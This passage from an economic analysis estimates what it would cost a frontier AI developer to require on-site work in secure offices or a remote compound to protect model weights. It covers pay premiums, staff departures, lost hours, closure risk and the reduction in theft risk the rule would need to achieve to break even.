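$1.5 million ÷ 0.462 ≈ $3.2 million.

At Anthropic, the figure was $6.6 million over the last 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The estimate uses $3 million as the middle value and $6.6 million as the high value.

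Revenue per employee overstates what one person adds, because most of the revenue goes to computing. Anthropic had an operating margin of minus 3% in its latest quarter. On the other hand, revenue comes from existing models, and a researcher's work this year mostly affects later ones.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are another reason to value an hour of work at more than its wage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 in the research teams. It also reports that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. In April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, passed its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock pay (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value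 exceeds monthly employee costs*). If a researcher cannot log in from home, some of those agents finish their tasks in the evening and sit idle until she returns in the morning.

Anthropic produced all these figures itself while preparing to sell shares. The figures also measure how much the agents were used, which may differ from how much value they added. But the direction is plausible, so a figure for Y based on pay alone is more likely too low than too high.

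### Keeping people or replacing them

A company that ends home working can pay its staff enough extra to accept the change, or pay nothing extra and replace those who leave. Q is the cost of either response, or of a mix of the two.

Adding both in full would count the same loss twice. People who receive the full pay premium have no new reason to resign. The departure figures come from firms that, as far as anyone knows, did not pay staff for their lost home days. If the company compensates a share a of its staff,

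Q = a × premium + (1 − a) × added departures × cost of one replacement.

The best guesses were a premium of 5% of pay, or $75,000 a year, and 3 more departures a year for every 100 senior staff.

Replacing a frontier researcher has no published price. Trip.com's estimate of $20,000 for each person it lost is little help, because its engineers earned a small fraction of what AI researchers earn. A rough figure can come from three parts:

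- The desk stays empty for 63 days, the average at the 54 large firms after their return-to-office mandates. The company loses $3 million a year of output but saves $1.5 million a year of pay, so the net loss is about $0.26 million.
- The new hire works at half speed for six months, an assumption, which costs $0.75 million.
- Recruiters' fees and a signing award come to 20% of a year's pay, also an assumption, or $0.3 million.

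The total is about $1.3 million, nearly a year's pay. It is $0.7 million at the low value of Y and $2.8 million at the high value. Vetting could add to each of these figures. The draft *SL5 Standard* calls for interviews with candidates and their references at its top two levels, and for restrictions on what people at the highest level do after they leave. The draft does not estimate how long the vetting would take or how many candidates those terms would put off.

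At $1.3 million per replacement, three extra departures per 100 people cost $39,000 a year for each covered person. A company that compensated half its staff would therefore have

Q = 0.5 × $75,000 + 0.5 × $39,000 = $57,000.

Adding the full premium to the full cost of departures would give $114,000, exactly twice as much.

On these numbers, letting people leave is cheaper than paying everyone to stay. A company might still prefer to pay, because the $39,000 doesn't include the cost of any secrets that leavers take with them. It could also offer the money only to the people it most wants to keep.

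The number of departures depends on how many people were leaving anyway. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, as Fortune (2025) reported. If those shares describe two full years of service, about 11% of Anthropic's recent hires left each year and 18% of OpenAI's:

1 − √0.80 ≈ 0.11 and 1 − √0.67 ≈ 0.18.

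The average mandate raised departures by about 14%. The same increase would add 1.5 leavers per 100 staff at Anthropic and 2.5 at OpenAI. SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. A developer in OpenAI's position would take a large risk by adopting an on-site-only rule if its competitors did not.

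Share listings make the cost harder to estimate. Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June, including $50.1 billion in options that holders could already exercise. Eligible staff may sell up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. People who have become rich and no longer depend on unvested shares can more easily refuse a rule they dislike, and a 5% raise may not mean much to them.

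### Hours lost and gained

The largest part of h is evening and weekend work. In the earlier example of a researcher near a secure site, lost evenings and trips came to about 9% of her hours. The middle estimate assumes that she makes up nearly half of this by staying later at the office, which leaves 5%. The low estimate is 2%, and the high estimate is 25%, which applies to someone who does all her out-of-hours work at home, travels for two weeks a year and makes up none of the lost time.

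For f, the earlier estimate of time lost to trips outside ranged from 2.1% to 12.5% of the day. The middle estimate uses 2%, near the low end. The low value is zero, for a company where locking phones away saves as much time by reducing distraction as the trips take, or where phones are already banned.

The range for g was −5% to +5%, with a best guess of zero. Changes in hiring may push g down slightly, because juniors gain most from sitting near experienced colleagues, and Financial Express reports that their share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. But *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff also spend more time in meetings, which are easy to hold on site.

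| Input, per covered person per year | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, keeping or replacing her | $0 | $57,000 | $285,000 |
| Y, value of her output | $1.5 million | $3 million | $6.6 million |
| h, work lost off site | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| f, time lost to entry and device rules | 0% | 2% | 12.5% |
| g, output gained from presence | +5% | 0% | −5% |

The low value of Q applies if no additional employees leave and the company pays no premium, as may have happened at Amazon and Google in 2023. The high value applies if the company pays everyone a 19% premium.

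### Three ways to apply the rule

The first two cases use secure offices in the cities where staff already live, which the draft *SL5 Standard* permits. In one case the rule covers only the most sensitive work, which is assumed to occupy 200 of the 1,000 technical staff, and in the other it covers all 1,000.

The remaining case is a single remote site with living quarters, the strictest reading of RAND's level 5. No study covers it. Leaving a city for a guarded compound, perhaps with a partner who has to give up a job, is very different from losing two days a week of working from home. The estimate uses premiums of 20%, 50% and 100% of pay, which are guesses. Replacing reluctant staff would not avoid the premium, because their replacements would have to live there too.

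One advantage of a remote site is that someone who lives five minutes from the secure room can go back after dinner, with a colleague from next door to satisfy two-person integrity. The estimate therefore sets h at 0%, 4% or 9%, for lost trips and, at the high end, extra time away to see family. Y, f and g stay the same.

| Case, 1,000 technical staff | People covered | Low, $ million a year | Middle | High |
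|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure offices, most sensitive work only | 200 | −9 | 53 | 620 |
| Secure offices, all technical work | 1,000 | −45 | 267 | 3,100 |
| One remote site with living quarters | 1,000 | 225 | 930 | 3,200 |

For secure offices, the middle calculation is

$57,000 + $3 million × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0) = $267,000 per covered person.

That is about 18% of her pay. If Anthropic applied the rule to all of its roughly 3,000 technical staff, it would cost about $800 million a year. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the cost would be a little under 2% of revenue.

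The negative numbers in the low column mean that the rule would save money, because people would gain more from working together than they would lose. The high column is hard to believe because it requires every input to take its worst value at once, and it puts the cost for secure offices at twice the payroll.

The office cases also assume that everyone lives within reach of a secure room. If 100 of the 1,000 do not, and all of them leave rather than move, replacing them would cost about $130 million in the first year, 1.5 times as much as the rest of the rule.

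Covering only 200 people may split teams between secure and ordinary rooms. If that slowed the other 800 by 1%, the developer would lose $24 million a year, and the total cost of this option would rise from $53 million to $77 million, still less than a third of the cost of covering everyone.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows the estimated cost of secure offices for all technical work when one input changes at a time and the rest stay at their middle values. The middle result is $267 million.

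| Input changed | Result at its low-cost value, $ million | Result at its high-cost value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, work lost off site | 177 | 867 | 690 |
| f, entry and device rules | 207 | 582 | 375 |
| Y, value of output | 162 | 519 | 357 |
| g, gain from presence | 117 | 417 | 300 |
| Q, keeping or replacing people | 210 | 495 | 285 |

The work that staff can no longer do off site affects the estimate most, but the evidence for it is the weakest of any input. The high figure is based on out-of-hours work by staff at an Indian IT company. A developer could get a much better figure from its own remote login records, which show how often its researchers connect in the evening, at weekends and while travelling. If it found very little such work, its estimate would fall to around $177 million.

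Employers and staff tend to argue about pay and resignations, yet Q has the smallest spread in the table. Consider a company like xAI, whose researchers seem to come in every day already. It would have no home days to buy back, so Q would be close to zero, but its staff would still lose their evenings and their time at the lockers. The cost would be about

1,000 × $3 million × 0.07 = $210 million,

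or nearly four-fifths of the middle estimate. Existing office attendance reduces the cost much less than one might expect.

If the five inputs vary independently, they are unlikely to all be high or all be low at once. A standard way to combine them is to take how far each input moves the result from the middle estimate, square those distances, add the squares and take the square root. Applied to the table, this gives a range of roughly $50 million to $1 billion a year. That range is no more reliable than the guesses behind it, but it is more believable than the −$45 million to $3.1 billion obtained by moving all five inputs at once.

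The formula omits some costs that come from other rules. The *SL5 Standard* prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights, and staff would have to test and cryptographically sign all code before running it there. This would slow researchers who study a model's internal workings, even if they never wanted to work from home. The standard lets AI models write and run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network, so some research could continue overnight without staff present.

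### Secure rooms and site closures

Floor space adds surprisingly little. By MITRE's estimate, a SCIF costs about twice as much per square foot as a standard office, and Anthropic's new office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, allows 200 square feet per desk. If fitting out an ordinary office costs $300 per square foot, an assumed figure, the extra cost of a secure one is

200 × $300 = $60,000 per desk,

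or $60 million for 1,000 people. Spread over ten years, that is $6 million a year. The true price could be several times higher, especially under the stricter shielding standards of 2025, and still be small next to the cost of lost work. A remote site would also need housing. At an assumed $500,000 per home, spread over 20 years, that adds $25 million a year.

A night shift could cost more than the rooms. Each room that needs two people present around the clock would take about seven extra engineers, as calculated earlier, which is over $10 million a year at $1.5 million each. The company would recover some of h, so the totals below leave the night shift out.

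A closure like that of 2020, if it halved protected work for six months once in twenty years, would cost 1.25% of a year's output on average, as worked out earlier. For 1,000 people at $3 million each, that is

0.0125 × $3 billion = $37.5 million a year.

If a loss like this happened every five years, it would average $150 million a year. The whole loss is due to the on-site-only rule, because without it staff could have continued working from home.

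Short closures could matter just as much. Closing every secure room for one week a year because of a fire, flood or failed alarm system would cost about $65 million, assuming 46 working weeks a year and no one making up the lost work. Offices in several cities would rarely close at the same time, which is a strong argument against a single site. A remote compound might do better than offices in an epidemic, because residents could isolate themselves, but a wildfire there would close their workplace and their homes on the same day. For lack of data on how these risks compare, the table uses the same closure cost per person for all three cases.

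| Middle estimate, $ million a year | Secure offices, most sensitive work only | Secure offices, all technical work | One remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and output | 53 | 267 | 930 |
| Secure rooms | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Housing | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Expected cost of closures | 8 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 62 | 311 | 999 |

### How much theft the rule has to prevent

The rule pays for itself if

fall in the yearly chance of a major theft > yearly cost ÷ loss from one theft.

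Nobody knows how much a developer would lose from a major theft of AI secrets, so any figure is an assumption. One option is to assume a loss of 5% of the company's value. Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its proposed price range in November, according to Observer. A developer a third of its size, with 1,000 technical staff, would then be worth about $340 billion, and a 5% loss would be $17 billion.

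The table shows how many percentage points the rule would have to take off the annual chance of a major theft. The last row is for the cheaper measures described earlier, such as managed laptops and physical login keys, at the assumed $5,000 per person per year.

| Measure | Theft costs 1% of value ($3.4 billion) | 5% ($17 billion) | 10% ($34 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure offices, most sensitive work only | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
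| Secure offices, all technical work | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One remote site with living quarters | 29 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Remote work with cheaper measures | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Take the column for a $17 billion loss. A rule that covers all technical staff must reduce the yearly chance of a major theft by 1.8 points. It hinders only some of the ways to steal, so suppose that it prevents a quarter of the thefts that would still happen under the cheaper measures. The chance before the rule would then have to be at least 7.3% a year, which implies better than even odds of a major theft within ten years:

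1 − (1 − 0.073)¹⁰ ≈ 0.53.

Someone who expects a determined attack by a state might accept those odds. If the rule covers only the most sensitive work, the required chance is about 1.5% a year, or 14% over ten years, which far more people would probably accept. The comparison assumes that the company has correctly identified its most valuable secrets and that a thief would gain little from the rest.

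With half the staff compensated, a rule that covers everyone would cause about 15 extra resignations a year. If each leaver took know-how to a rival, and this cost the company $5 million, the rule would have to prevent another $75 million of expected theft losses a year to break even. If a theft would cost $17 billion, the rule would have to cut the annual chance of one by a further 0.4 percentage points.

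The loss to the company may also be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. A state that stole a frontier model could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, and most of that harm would not affect the developer's share price. If a government put the total harm at $100 billion, a rule for all technical staff would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by only 0.3 percentage points to justify its cost. A developer could reasonably reject the rule even if its government had good reason to require it or help pay for it.
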